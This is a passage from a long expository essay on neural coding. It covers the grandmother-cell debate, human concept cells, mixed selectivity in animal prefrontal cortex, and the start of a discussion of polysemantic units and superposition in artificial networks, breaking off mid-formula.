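Jeffrey Bowers argued in *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells* (2009) that the recordings are compatible with localist models in psychology. *Psychological Review* published the article and, in 2010, two replies. Bowers's criterion is whether a neuron "codes for more than one thing", regardless of how many things it responds to. His example was a model of reading with one unit for each word. The input *blur* strongly activates the unit for *blur* and weakly activates the unit for *blue*, but the second unit still codes only for *blue*.

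In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, Bowers says he thinks critics should test the hypothesis that a neuron responds most strongly to one familiar thing and less strongly to similar things, and that the brain identifies the thing when the neuron's firing passes a threshold. This could explain why the cell that fired to Oprah Winfrey also fired, more weakly, to Whoopi Goldberg.

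The view that a cell codes only for the thing that excites it most is harder to reconcile with the estimate that each cell responds to 50 to 150 things. If a cell responds to 50 things, a picture that excites it has only a 1 in 50 chance of showing the thing it codes for. The Aniston cell would then almost certainly code for something else, and its five spikes against a nearly silent background would be one of its weaker responses. Bowers suggested that the 50 to 150 stimuli might all show the same person. Plaut and McClelland rejected this in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* because the estimate is based on the share of distinct things that a cell responds to. If one person made up 0.2 percent of everything a patient could recognise, the patient would recognise only 500 things.

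Plaut and McClelland also argued that Bowers had confused activity with knowledge. In the reading model, only the connections of a single unit store the knowledge that *time* is a word, so removing that unit removes the word. This knowledge is local even though *time* activates many units. Conversely, a recording of a very selective neuron shows where activity occurs, but not which connections store what the patient knows about Jennifer Aniston.

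Their main objection concerned what counts as one thing. A person's grandmother is an easy case, but most things people recognise are new to them, such as the piece of toast Bowers ate on a particular morning. If the brain has a unit for toast in general, that unit cannot distinguish rye from white or butter from jam. Adding units for those kinds does not solve the problem, because some further difference will matter in some situation. If each remembered piece of toast has its own unit and all of them help to recognise the next piece, knowledge of toast is spread across many units.

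In his reply that year, Bowers wrote that a grandmother cell needs to code only for a class of familiar things. McClelland needs a unit for a particular tulip on his dining table, he argued, only if he can tell it from other tulips. Otherwise a general tulip cell is enough, and active neurons at lower levels make each tulip look different. Bowers thus answers the complaint that the brain would run out of neurons, but he also concedes that the appearance of a particular tulip is represented by a pattern over many cells, much like the combinations of cardinal cells that Barlow proposed.

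Bowers used the same argument against Chang and Tsao's experiment in 2017. He wrote that no theory predicts that a monkey has a cell for the face of a human it has never met. Bowers, Martin and Gale also say in *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments* that the issue is how the brain identifies familiar things. This is a fair criticism of the monkey experiment as a test of grandmother cells, but it does not apply to the epilepsy patients, who knew the people in the pictures.

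Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010), members of the recording team, gave the other reply in *Measuring sparseness in the brain*. They argued that local, distributed and grandmother-cell codes lie on one continuum and are difficult to tell apart in real data, and suggested describing each brain area by a measure of sparseness instead. But as with the monkey neurons, such a measure gives the same score to a cell that responds to Aniston and Kudrow as to one that responds to Aniston and a waffle iron.

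Plaut and McClelland defined a neuron's "perplexity" as how unrelated the things that excite it are, and called a neuron "multiplex" if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. Interpretability researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. A multiplex neuron can also be very sparse. For example, a place cell in the rodent hippocampus fires when the animal is in a certain spot, and that spot can be completely different in two very similar enclosures. Nobody in the exchange had measured the perplexity of human concept cells.

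### Linked by experience or shared by chance?

De Falco, Ison and colleagues (2016), in *Long-term coding of personal and universal associations underlying the memory web*, measured how closely related the concepts that excite a single cell are. They asked patients how strongly they associated the people and places in the pictures with one another, and also used a web-based measure of association. Neurons that responded to more than one concept typically responded to related ones. The scores were important because an experimenter who already knows which two celebrities excite a cell can nearly always think of some connection between them.

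A correlation of this kind does not show that experience created the double response. To test whether experience can create one, Ison, Quian Quiroga and Fried (2015), in *Rapid Encoding of New Memories by Individual Neurons in the Human Brain*, had patients learn to associate a picture of a person with an unrelated picture of a place, as if remembering that they had met the person there. Within a few trials, a large proportion of the neurons that responded to one picture began to respond to the other as well.

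Such a neuron may still have a single meaning, because the two pictures now belong to one remembered event. In *Encoding of long-term associations through neural unitization*, Rey, De Falco and colleagues (2018) use "unitization" to describe how the medial temporal lobe encodes lasting associations.

Chance sharing would produce a different pattern. If the brain chose the cells for each thing independently, like the random patterns in Willshaw's memory, a sparseness of 0.54 percent would mean that Aniston excited about 5.4 million of a billion neurons. About 29,000 of those (0.54 percent) would also respond to Kudrow, and just as many to a waffle iron. Learning that Aniston and Kudrow are colleagues would not change either number. Association, by contrast, increases the overlap only between things the person has learned to link.

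The two kinds of overlap also affect memory differently. If activity spreads from Aniston's cells to Kudrow's, thinking of one actress helps the patient recall the other, whereas activity that spreads to the waffle iron's cells only interferes. A brain that shares cells by chance does so despite this interference because it has too few cells to keep every memory separate. Overlap through association would be useful even if the brain had enough cells.

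Both processes could affect the same neuron. *Neuronal allocation and sparse coding of episodic memories in the human hippocampus* examined which cells respond when a person later recognises an item. It found signs of sparse coding only in the hippocampus, and only for remembered items that the person had first seen when firing was relatively high. If cells become part of a memory because they happen to be excitable when it forms, one cell could easily become part of two otherwise unrelated memories.

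The choice of pictures makes unrelated responses difficult to find. Suppose that, out of 10,000 things, a cell responds to the four stars of one sitcom and 50 unrelated things. The patient loves the sitcom and mentions it in the interview, so all four actors are among the 88 pictures. On average, the other 84 pictures will include only 0.42 of the 50 unrelated things. The experimenters would usually see only the four related responses, even though most of the things that excite the cell are unrelated. De Falco and colleagues' finding shows that association shapes these cells, but not what share of a cell's 50 to 150 things association explains. Estimating that share would require several hundred pictures chosen independently of the patient's interests.

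Larger samples of neurons provide some evidence that concepts do not share neurons entirely at random. Reber, Bausch and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, recorded from 4,917 units in 25 patients who viewed ten pictures from each of ten categories. A computer program trained to recognise the categories from the units' activity could also classify pictures left out of its training. If neurons were assigned to concepts at random, the pattern for a new animal would resemble the pattern for a tool as much as that for another animal, and the program would have failed. This result applies to the population as a whole, so each cell could still have many arbitrary responses. Pictures from the same category may also look alike, which could explain some of the program's success.

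### Things that look alike

Runnan Cao and her colleagues think that visual similarity explains much of this selectivity. For *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), they recorded from 3,581 neurons in 19 patients and found neurons that responded to faces with similar visual features. The amygdala is next to the hippocampus and is also part of the medial temporal lobe.

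*A neuronal code for object representation and memory in the human amygdala* (Cao, Brunner and colleagues, 2025) extended this to other objects. Fifteen patients viewed 500 photographs, ten from each of 50 categories. The experimenters used an image-recognition network to describe the photographs and a second program to arrange them on a flat map, with similar ones close together. They then looked for regions of the map where a neuron fired more than expected by chance. Of 874 neurons, 89 had such a region, covering about 2 to 10 percent of the map.

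This differs from the axis code that Chang and Tsao found in monkeys, where a cell fires more the further a face lies along one direction. A cell with a region responds inside that region and much less outside it in every direction. In the human data, 3.2 percent of neurons fitted an axis, fewer than the 5 percent expected by chance.

One photograph labelled "apple" showed a room with pictures of apples in it, but on the map it lay among photographs of chairs in rooms. A neuron that responded to chairs also responded to this photograph, so the neuron's activity followed what the picture looked like rather than its label.

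Cao and colleagues found 121 neurons that responded to particular categories. Of these, 39 responded to one category and 82 to several, 5.4 on average. Poor spike sorting probably does not explain why some neurons responded to several categories, because both groups were equally well separated from neighbouring cells. For 45 of the 82, the categories lay together in one region of the map, so the neuron could be responding to a shared appearance. The categories of the other 37 lay in separate regions.

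These 37 neurons are the best candidates for polysemantic cells in the human recordings, but some may have been selected by chance. The first test for a category-selective neuron had a 5 percent false-positive rate, so about 44 of the 874 neurons would pass it by chance. Some of those would fail the second test, which required a response 1.5 standard deviations above the baseline. A neuron that passed both by chance would probably respond to categories scattered over the map, as these 37 do. The map also shows only visual similarity, so a kettle and a teacup could lie far apart on it even if the patient has often used them together.

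Visual features cannot explain why a unit responds to both a picture and the written name of what it shows. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reports 314 units that responded to exactly one picture, and 86 of them also responded to the written name. Most did not, so many of the 314 could be responding to visual features while a smaller group responds to the concept.

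Both kinds of cell could belong to the same pathway. In *A neural computational framework for face processing in the human temporal lobe*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a dense code for features in the ventral temporal cortex that becomes a sparse code for identity in the medial temporal lobe. Each group also used pictures that favoured finding the kind of cell it reported. The photographs of ordinary objects that Cao, Zhang and colleagues showed were less likely to excite cells for particular people than the pictures of celebrities and relatives in Quian Quiroga's sessions.

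### The same person in another story

Through experience, a cell could also come to stand for something more specific than a person, such as that person in one situation. Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, tested this with nine patients. For each session they chose two people or places that excited different neurons and put each into two short stories. In one story, the narrator spends Christmas at the Iguazu waterfalls and meets the actor Jackie Chan. The patients learned the four stories and retold them, repeating this 10 to 15 times.

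Thirty-three of the 737 units distinguished the two people or places during learning. Only one of these also responded differently to the two stories about the same person. The experimenters could analyse activity from the patients' retelling of the stories for 22 of the 33 units, and none showed a difference between stories. A program that used all the units in a session identified the person or place with 84 percent accuracy, but the story with 46 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50 percent.

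Rey and colleagues also checked the other 704 units for responses to only one story and found none. With a 1 percent false-positive rate, about seven units should have passed by chance, so the test was probably not very sensitive for neurons that rarely fire. A separate equivalence test supports their conclusion, because in at least 95 percent of the comparisons that showed no difference between stories, the responses were close enough to count as the same.

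This finding conflicts with one part of Cao and colleagues' account, the "intricate interplay" between visual regions and the context of a memory task, but not with the regions themselves. A cell tuned to faces like Jackie Chan's would respond equally in both stories, and so would a cell for Jackie Chan. Rey and colleagues used only two people or places in each session, so they could not tell these possibilities apart or find out how many other people excited the same cell.

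Other recordings give conflicting evidence on whether a few neurons respond to combinations. Kolibius, Roux and colleagues (2023), in *Hippocampal neurons code individual episodic memories in humans*, report neurons that represent single episodes, but Rey and colleagues did not find such neurons. *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context* describes an experiment in which patients answered different questions about the same pictures. Largely separate groups of neurons represented the picture and the question, but 50 neurons responded to a specific combination of picture and question.

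## Why would a neuron mix unrelated variables?

The 50 neurons that responded to one picture only during one question were a minority in the medial temporal lobe. Physiologists had found many more cells of this kind in the prefrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobe that matters most for flexible behaviour. A prefrontal neuron's firing may depend on what the animal sees, which rule it is following and which movement it is about to make. Most experimenters were looking for cells with one clear role and did not know what to do with these. Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024) recall in *Mixed selectivity* that the idea that a neuron could do more than one thing was at first "blasphemy". At a major meeting, someone accused one of them of "turning cortex into a bowl of porridge".

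Their defence of the porridge is that mixing makes things easier for the neurons that come next.

### One neuron, two signals

A neuron has mixed selectivity if its activity depends consistently on two or more statistically independent variables, meaning that the value of one gives no information about the others. Tye and colleagues illustrate this with an animal that receives one of two context signals and then chooses between two cues. The context determines which choice earns a reward. One of the animal's neurons receives input from a cell that signals the cue and another that signals the context. It fires only if its total input exceeds a threshold, and above the threshold its firing rate rises in proportion to the input.

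Suppose each of the two input cells delivers 10 units of current when active. The neuron's type then depends only on its connections and its threshold. The rates in the table are invented.

| Type | Connections | Threshold | Neither input active | Context only | Cue only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Cue | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Linear mixed | Cue and context | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
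| Nonlinear mixed | Cue and context | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Adding firing rates shows which of the two mixed neurons is linear. If a neuron's response is a weighted sum of the two variables, its rates for "neither" and "both" add up to the same total as its rates for "context only" and "cue only". Both totals are 20 for the linear neuron, but they are 5 and 0 for the nonlinear one. The two neurons have the same inputs and connections, and one is nonlinear only because its threshold is higher.

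To classify a recorded neuron, experimenters fit a regression that predicts its firing rate from the task variables. The neuron is pure if only one variable improves the prediction and mixed if several do. The mixing is nonlinear if adding products of variables improves the prediction of new data.

Whether a neuron counts as mixed depends on which variables the experimenter puts into the regression. Tye and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to praise in an email and to spoken praise. It has linear mixed selectivity for written and spoken praise, but it could equally be described as having pure selectivity for the total amount of praise. The taste neurons raised the same difficulty, since they could be described as responding to both quinine and acid or simply to danger.

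### Four conditions as four points

Tye and colleagues illustrate the use of nonlinear mixing with a mouse that smells fruit on another mouse's breath. The smell shows that this kind of fruit is safe, so the mouse should eat a fruit it finds only if that fruit is the kind it smelled. Let C be the smell on the breath (0 for banana, 1 for strawberry) and S the fruit in front of the mouse, coded the same way.

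Three neurons respond to these events. The first fires at rate C and the second at rate S. The table gives three versions of the third neuron: a pure one with rate 1 − S, a linear mixed one with rate 1 − (S + C)/2, and a nonlinear mixed one with rate 1 − S × C.

| Smell (C) | Fruit (S) | Eat? | Pure: 1 − S | Linear: 1 − (S + C)/2 | Nonlinear: 1 − S × C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana (0) | Banana (0) | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
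| Banana (0) | Strawberry (1) | No | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Strawberry (1) | Banana (0) | No | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Strawberry (1) | Strawberry (1) | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each condition is a point in a space with three axes, one for each neuron's firing rate. With the pure neuron, the four points are the corners of a rectangle. Replacing it with the linear neuron tilts and skews the rectangle, but all four points still lie on one plane. With the nonlinear neuron, the points no longer share a plane and form the corners of a tetrahedron, a solid with four triangular faces.

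A later neuron that adds up its weighted inputs and fires if the sum passes a threshold is called a linear readout. It divides the space with a flat plane and fires for the points on one side. It can easily respond to strawberries and ignore the smell. The eating rule is harder because it is a version of exclusive-or, in which the answer depends on whether two things are the same or different.

On the flat figures, the two "yes" points are at opposite corners, and so are the two "no" points. The diagonals cross at their midpoints, so no plane can have one pair on each side. The same limit kept a response unit from picking out two dots by their separate horizontal and vertical positions. In the table, the rates of the pure neuron, the linear neuron and the neurons for C and S each add up to 1 over the two "yes" rows and also over the two "no" rows, so no weighted sum of them can separate the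 two pairs.

The nonlinear neuron's rates add up to 1 over the "yes" rows but to 2 over the "no" rows, and this difference is enough for a readout to solve the task. Suppose the readout starts with a constant input of 3 units, and each unit of activity subtracts 1 if it comes from the C or S neuron and 2 if it comes from the nonlinear one. The total is then 1 in the two matching conditions and 0 in the other two, so a threshold of 0.5 separates them. The units for *wi* and *le* in the three-letter words served the same purpose, in what was called conjunctive coding.

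With four conditions, a linear readout from pure neurons can sort the conditions into "yes" and "no" in 14 of the 16 possible ways. It fails only on exclusive-or and its reverse. The share of tasks it can perform falls quickly as variables are added. With three two-valued variables it is 104 of 256, and with four variables it is 1,882 of 65,536, or about 3 percent. If the neurons mix all the variables nonlinearly and in sufficiently different ways, a linear readout can perform all of these tasks.

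A local code has the same advantage. If four neurons each respond to one combination of smell and fruit, their activity patterns also form a tetrahedron. This is why a later unit could pick out any set of objects from the local code for coloured shapes. Unlike the sharing of units in Willshaw's memory, mixing does not save many neurons compared with a local code, because a population cannot have more dimensions than neurons. Mixing instead lets a simple later neuron pick out more sets of combinations than it could if each neuron responded to only one variable.

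### Rosenblatt's random layer

Tye and colleagues think that Frank Rosenblatt was probably the first to realise that mixing is important. He described his perceptron, an early learning network, in *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1962). It is now best known in a simplified form in which the inputs connect directly to the output, but the original had an intermediate layer of units with random connections to the inputs. The network had to learn only the connections from this layer to the output.

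In the mouse's case, one random unit might receive excitation from both the C and the S neurons and fire only if both are active. Another might receive excitation from C and inhibition from S, and so fire when the mouse smelled strawberry but found a banana. Most such units are useless for any given task, but with enough of them, some weighted sum of their activity will solve it. The connections can therefore form before the task is known.

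Later networks with random connections use the same idea. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* (2016) reports simulations of 1,000 such units, 99.9 percent of which responded to a nonlinear combination of the choice and the phase of the task. Any group of neurons with thresholds and varied inputs will probably mix variables, whether or not later neurons use the result. This makes mixing plausible in a brain, but it also weakens mixing as evidence that the brain uses it. To argue that mixing matters, an experimenter has to connect it with what the animal does.

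### Cats, dogs and cars

Around 2010, physiologists were still debating whether prefrontal neurons are specialists or generalists. The question was hard to settle because nearly all of them trained each monkey on a single problem. Cromer, Roy and Miller, in *Representation of Multiple, Independent Categories in the Primate Prefrontal Cortex* (2010), trained two monkeys on two problems, distinguishing cats from dogs and sports cars from sedans. A computer blended the pictures in steps, so a picture could be 60 percent cat and 40 percent dog and still count as a cat.

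On each trial, a monkey saw a sample picture for 600 milliseconds, waited one second and then saw a test picture from the same set. The monkey had to release a bar if the two pictures belonged to the same category. The experimenters recorded from 455 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex without selecting them in advance.

Of these, 236 neurons fired at different rates for cats and dogs, for sports cars and sedans, or for both pairs. Sixty-three distinguished only the animals, 69 only the cars, and 104 distinguished both pairs. The neurons that distinguished both pairs separated each one more clearly than the neurons that distinguished only that pair. If the two kinds of sensitivity were independent, about 63 neurons should have had both. Part of this excess may arise because a neuron passes any statistical test more easily if it fires many spikes or was recorded especially cleanly.

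The pairings look arbitrary. A neuron that preferred cats was about as likely to prefer sports cars as sedans, and all four combinations were similarly common. A neuron could also distinguish the animals early in the trial and the cars late, or the reverse. No obvious property unites cats with sedans, so these neurons resemble polysemantic units more than a neuron that responds to one combination of colour and direction does. But an animal and a car never appeared in the same trial, so the experiment cannot show whether a neuron's responses to them add up or interact.

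The match task is a form of exclusive-or, since the monkey had to decide whether the sample and the test were the same or different. Cromer and colleagues found that 190 of the 455 neurons fired differently for matches and non-matches. The prefrontal cortex therefore contains a signal that a linear readout could not get from pure neurons, which would each encode only the sample or only the test. The recordings do not show where the brain computes this signal.

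A smaller share of neurons handled both sets of categories when the sets competed. In another experiment in the same laboratory, led by Jefferson Roy, monkeys sorted the same pictures of cats and dogs in two ways, with a signal indicating which to use. Only 24 percent of the category-sensitive neurons distinguished both pairs of categories, compared with 44 percent in the experiment with animals and cars. Cromer and colleagues suggest that the brain can suppress the wrong categories more easily if they have their own neurons, and that prefrontal neurons may serve several purposes unless there is a reason to keep those purposes separate.

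The difference is less sharp than it looks from the percentages. In the experiment with competing categories, 49 of 536 neurons distinguished both pairs, more than the 30 or so expected by chance. The percentage was lower partly because fewer neurons were sensitive to either pair.

*Emergence of task-dependent representations in working memory circuits* (2014) sums up the two experiments with the phrase "it depends on the tasks". Awan, Mushiake and Matsuzaka (2023), in *Non-overlapping sets of neurons encode behavioral response determinants across different tasks*, found another case of separation in monkeys' posterior medial prefrontal cortex. During two versions of a reaching task, largely different neurons carried the information that determined the response in each version.

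### Twenty-four conditions

In 2013, Mattia Rigotti and colleagues, including Earl Miller from Cromer's experiment, tried to connect mixing with behaviour. They analysed existing recordings from 237 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. Each monkey saw two different objects from a set of four, one after the other, and had to remember which objects it had seen and in what order.

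After a delay, the monkey took one of two tests, which alternated in blocks of 100 to 150 trials. In the recognition test, it saw another sequence and had to release a bar if the sequence matched the first. In the recall test, it saw three objects and had to look at the two it remembered, in the right order. Four possible first objects, three possible second objects and two tests made 24 conditions.

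Many neurons showed nonlinear mixing. One responded when object C came first, and more strongly in recognition blocks than in recall blocks. Another responded when A or D came second, but mainly in recall blocks and only if C had come first.

Rigotti and colleagues then estimated how many dimensions the activity of the whole population had. Noise makes this difficult to measure directly, because random variation also spreads points out in every direction. Instead, they estimated how many of the possible ways of sorting the 24 conditions into "yes" and "no" a linear readout could perform on trials it had not been trained on. If that number is N, the dimensionality d is

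d = log₂ N.

There are 2²⁴ possible ways, or about 16.8 million, so d cannot exceed 24. (By this measure, the tetrahedron has a dimensionality of 4, because the readout's adjustable threshold counts as an extra dimension.)

During the delay after the second object, the estimated number of dimensions for the recorded neurons approached the maximum of 24. For simulated pure neurons with the same amount of noise, it stayed below 8, so a readout could perform fewer than 256 of the 16.8 million sortings. Pure neurons could hardly exceed this, because they need three dimensions to separate the four first objects, three more for the second objects and one for the type of test, or seven in total.

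To estimate the dimensionality of populations larger than 237 neurons, Rigotti and colleagues created artificial neurons by exchanging object labels. For example, they could use a neuron that responded to A before B to create an artificial one that responded to B before D. They checked that these neurons did not add dimensions of their own, but the method still assumes that the brain contains similar neurons for every combination of objects.

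Twenty-four neurons that each responded to only one condition would also have produced the maximum dimensionality. Rigotti and colleagues ruled out this explanation because most neurons responded in many conditions and the most selective ones contributed little to it.

They also tested whether the population carried information that no single neuron seemed to have. They added noise to each neuron's activity so that its average rate was the same in recognition and recall blocks, but kept the differences between individual conditions. By the usual definition, no neuron was then selective for the type of test. Suppose a neuron fires 10 spikes to object A and 20 to object B in recall blocks, and 20 to A and 10 to B in recognition blocks. Its average is 15 in both, so the average doesn't distinguish the two types of test. But if another neuron's activity shows that the object is A, 10 spikes means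 recall and 20 means recognition.

A decoding program could still identify the type of test from the altered data. Its accuracy was at chance early in the trial, when there were no objects to combine with the type of test, and rose towards the original level as the monkey saw more objects. Results were similar for the identity of each object. An experimenter who kept only the neurons with a clear average preference would therefore discard usable information.

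The most important result is that the dimensionality was significantly lower when the monkeys made mistakes. Rigotti and colleagues had enough errors to analyse 121 neurons in the recall test, which has 12 conditions. When the monkeys answered correctly, the dimensionality was close to its maximum of 12. The program could identify both objects equally well whether the answer was right or wrong, so the monkeys had apparently not forgotten what they saw. The difference between correct and wrong answers remained after the linear part of each neuron's response was removed, but became negligible when the nonlinear part was removed. Differences in firing rate, variability or the number of trials did not explain the lower dimensionality.

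This is the best evidence in the study that mixing matters for behaviour, but it is a correlation. Nobody disrupted the nonlinear part of the responses to see whether the monkey then made mistakes. Rigotti and colleagues suggest that the neurons may also mix in signals unrelated to the task, and that these signals vary more on error trials. Such signals could cause errors in some other way and reduce the dimensionality as a side effect.

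It is also unclear why the population should be able to support 16.8 million tasks when the monkey had learned two. A network trained for one task needs only the mixtures for that task. Tye and colleagues, who include Rigotti and Miller, reply that a group of neurons may not have enough information about which task it will serve. If the group's activity already has many dimensions, an animal can learn a new task by changing only the connections to a readout.

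### Mice at a junction

*A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* (2023) reports an experiment with mice that comes closer to testing causes. The mice had to combine something they remembered with something they saw to choose whether to turn left or right, and the correct direction was again an exclusive-or of the two. The experimenters used light to silence different areas of the cortex. The mice needed a network of visual, parietal and retrosplenial areas (the last lies along the midline, towards the back of the brain), especially when combining memory with vision.

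Neurons that signalled the correct direction were spread unevenly over the posterior cortex. Many of the nonlinear neurons responded to only one type of trial, and a relatively small number of them represented the direction accurately. This is nearly a local code for combinations, unlike the dense responses in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex. Both count as nonlinear mixing under the definition, so the term covers neurons that a physiologist could describe in one phrase as well as neurons that seem impossible to describe. Silencing a whole area also silences its pure neurons, so the experiment shows that the mice needed these areas but not that they needed the mixed neurons in them.

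### Fewer mistakes for the same spikes

Mixing may also be useful without a linear readout. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* (2020) argues that mixing makes a code more reliable and efficient in general, and so predicts that it should be common even when an animal has no complex task to perform.

For example, suppose that two pure neurons represent smell and fruit, and each fires 10 spikes if its variable is 1 and none if it is 0. Together they fire an average of 10 spikes per trial, and two conditions that differ only in the fruit differ by 10 spikes in one neuron. Now suppose instead that four neurons each fire 10 spikes for a different combination of smell and fruit. This requires two more neurons, but the average is still 10 spikes per trial, and any two conditions differ by 10 spikes in two neurons. Random variation is therefore less likely to turn one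 pattern into another.

The 2020 analysis tested the prediction on recordings from the lateral intraparietal area, a part of the parietal cortex, while monkeys sorted moving patterns into categories. The neurons also responded to a second feature unrelated to the category, and combining the two would not have helped any readout the monkeys needed. The analysis presents mixing in these neurons as evidence that the brain uses it for reliability. Random connections would also produce mixing, so its presence alone cannot show that the brain uses it for that purpose.

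This is compatible with Rigotti and colleagues' earlier description of nonlinear mixing as fragile, because they were concerned with a different kind of disturbance. In the four-neuron example, the noise is in each neuron's own spike count. Rigotti's theoretical argument is about irrelevant inputs that a nonlinear neuron combines with the relevant ones, so that its response to the same condition changes from trial to trial. A code can resist the first kind of noise well but the second poorly.

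### What mixing costs

The main disadvantage of mixing is weaker generalisation, as in the network with a separate unit for every species of ape. Suppose the mouse learns to approach strawberries, but only ever meets them after smelling banana. A pure neuron for strawberry is active after either smell, so what the mouse has learned carries over. But a neuron that responds only to strawberry after banana is silent when the smell changes, so the mouse has to learn again.

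Linear mixing does not have this drawback. The four conditions still form a flat figure, and the step from banana to strawberry has the same direction and length whatever the smell, so a readout trained to tell banana from strawberry with one smell also works with the other. For this reason, Tye and colleagues connect linear mixing with abstraction. They cite the example of Chang and Tsao's face cells, which respond to a weighted sum of facial measurements. However, *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* (2022), a review, says that physiologists have found little linear mixing. How common it appears depends largely on whether measurements such as nose width and eye size count as separate variables.

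Mixing everything is also impossible, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables, a problem that had worried Barlow and Feldman. Full flexibility needs roughly one neuron for each combination of values, so 20 two-valued variables would take 2²⁰ neurons, or about a million.

Tye and colleagues think the brain avoids this problem by mixing only the variables that matter for the current task. If 20 variables are split evenly between two tasks, the brain needs 2¹⁰ + 2¹⁰ = 2,048 neurons. They propose two mechanisms for selecting which variables to mix: rhythmic changes in electrical activity that make some neurons easier to excite at the same moment, and chemicals such as dopamine that affect only neurons with the right receptors. Both mechanisms affect how neurons respond, but their role in selecting variables is still a proposal.

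### Do mixed neurons come in types?

Each neuron can be represented as a point whose coordinates are its sensitivities to the different variables. The points form a continuous cloud if the brain mixes variables at random, and clusters if neurons come in types. Neurons in a cluster may still mix variables, since they might all respond to the same mixture. But clustering can limit flexibility, because if all the neurons of a type respond in the same way, adding more of them adds no dimensions to the population's activity. A population with eight such types has at most eight dimensions.

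In *A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making*, Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland (2014) found that neurons' response properties varied continuously, without forming distinct categories. Their rats heard clicks, saw flashes or both for one second, then reported whether the events came at a high or a low rate by moving to one of two ports. The researchers recorded from the posterior parietal cortex. When they inactivated this area, the rats made more mistakes about flashes but not about clicks, so the area contributes to at least part of the task.

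Sensitivity to the stimulus, sensitivity to the choice, and the time course of responses were distributed randomly across neurons. Raposo and colleagues also found that the population's activity varied along different dimensions when the rat was deciding than when it was moving. They concluded that one network can support both deciding and moving if later neurons read its activity in different ways.

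Hirokawa, Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables*, found that neurons in rats' orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobe above the eyes, fall into distinct clusters by their responses. The rats' task combined a perceptual judgement with rewards of different value. A clustering program that had no model of the task identified the clusters, and each cluster's responses matched one variable in a simple model of how the rats chose, such as confidence in the decision. The neurons that send their output to the striatum, a structure involved in selecting actions, carried a combined estimate of value. The experimenters knew where these neurons sent their signals as well as what they responded to, which is close to the labelled-line condition that nobody could test in the cortex in 1972.

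Other studies of the orbitofrontal cortex support Hirokawa and colleagues. In *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex*, Onken, Xie and colleagues (2019) studied monkeys making economic choices. They grouped neurons in two ways, by their responses alone and by the variables that best explained those responses, and measured how well the two groupings agreed. They found separate groups for the value of each offer, the chosen option and the chosen option's value. *Subpopulations of neurons in lOFC encode previous and current rewards* (2021) also reports a small number of clusters in rats, though two independent methods, used as a check, agreed clearly on only two of them.

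The largest data set comes from work on a related question in mice. *Thalamus-driven functional populations in frontal cortex support decision-making* (2022) describes 20,046 neurons from a frontal area that controls licking. The mice felt the position of a pole with their whiskers and, after a delay, licked left or right. The neurons' responses were diverse, but the same response profiles recurred across many animals. Large samples matter here because noise in a small sample can make real clusters look continuous. Small samples also carry the opposite risk, because most clustering programs will divide even continuous data into groups if set to do so.

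The results may differ because the studies looked at different brain areas. Raposo and colleagues studied the parietal cortex, while most of the evidence for types comes from the orbitofrontal cortex and its neighbours in the frontal lobe. Tye and colleagues expect such differences because, in their account, pure neurons are most common where signals enter the brain from the senses and where they leave it for the muscles. They also report that 10 to 15 percent of neurons in the amygdala respond to a signal that predicts a shock, compared with 30 to 40 percent in the prefrontal cortex, where the neurons have higher background firing rates and less distinct responses.

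The disagreement also depends on the choice of variables. As the evidence gets stronger, confidence normally rises when an animal is right and falls when it is wrong. A neuron that signals confidence therefore responds to a nonlinear mixture of evidence and outcome, and an experimenter whose regression included only those two variables would report mixed selectivity. Hirokawa and colleagues included confidence in their model, so they could report the same spikes as coming from a neuron for a single variable. The two approaches to the frontal cortex, which Christensen, Ott and Kepecs (2022) call "seemingly incompatible" in *Cognition and the single neuron*, are compatible in this case.

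Some findings about these neurons do not depend on settling the matter. In *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, Livi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) re-examined earlier results on how different layers of the mouse orbitofrontal cortex represent decision variables. The original analysis assigned one variable to each neuron. The new analysis used a regression that could assign several variables to a neuron but kept the number as small as possible, and it found the same organisation of the layers.

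## What makes units in artificial networks polysemantic?

Hinton could name a role for several units in his family-tree network, but later networks for recognising photographs contained many units that were harder to describe. In 2016 Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune described "multifaceted" units. A unit for grocery stores, for example, has to respond both to a shop front and to rows of vegetables. These look very different, but both are views of a grocery store, so the unit is not strictly polysemantic.

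In 2020 Chris Olah and his colleagues described a unit in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, for which nobody could name a common property. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, the unit responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah's team called this "polysemanticity". AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* gives the usual interpretation, that cats and cars share no underlying feature here and the unit just happened to acquire both. Later examples look equally arbitrary. Besides the ResNet50 unit for lipstick and wild boars, *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* mentions one that responded to hedge mazes and toy terriers.

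Researchers have proposed four explanations for polysemantic units. The network may have more features to represent than it has units. Two features may end up on the same unit by accident. The features may be separate but lie along directions that don't match individual units. Or the things a unit responds to may share a property that the experimenters have not noticed. One network could contain units of all four kinds.

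### More features than units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, developed the best-known explanation at Anthropic and Harvard. They treat a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activity. With d features and m units, the activity is

h = Wf,

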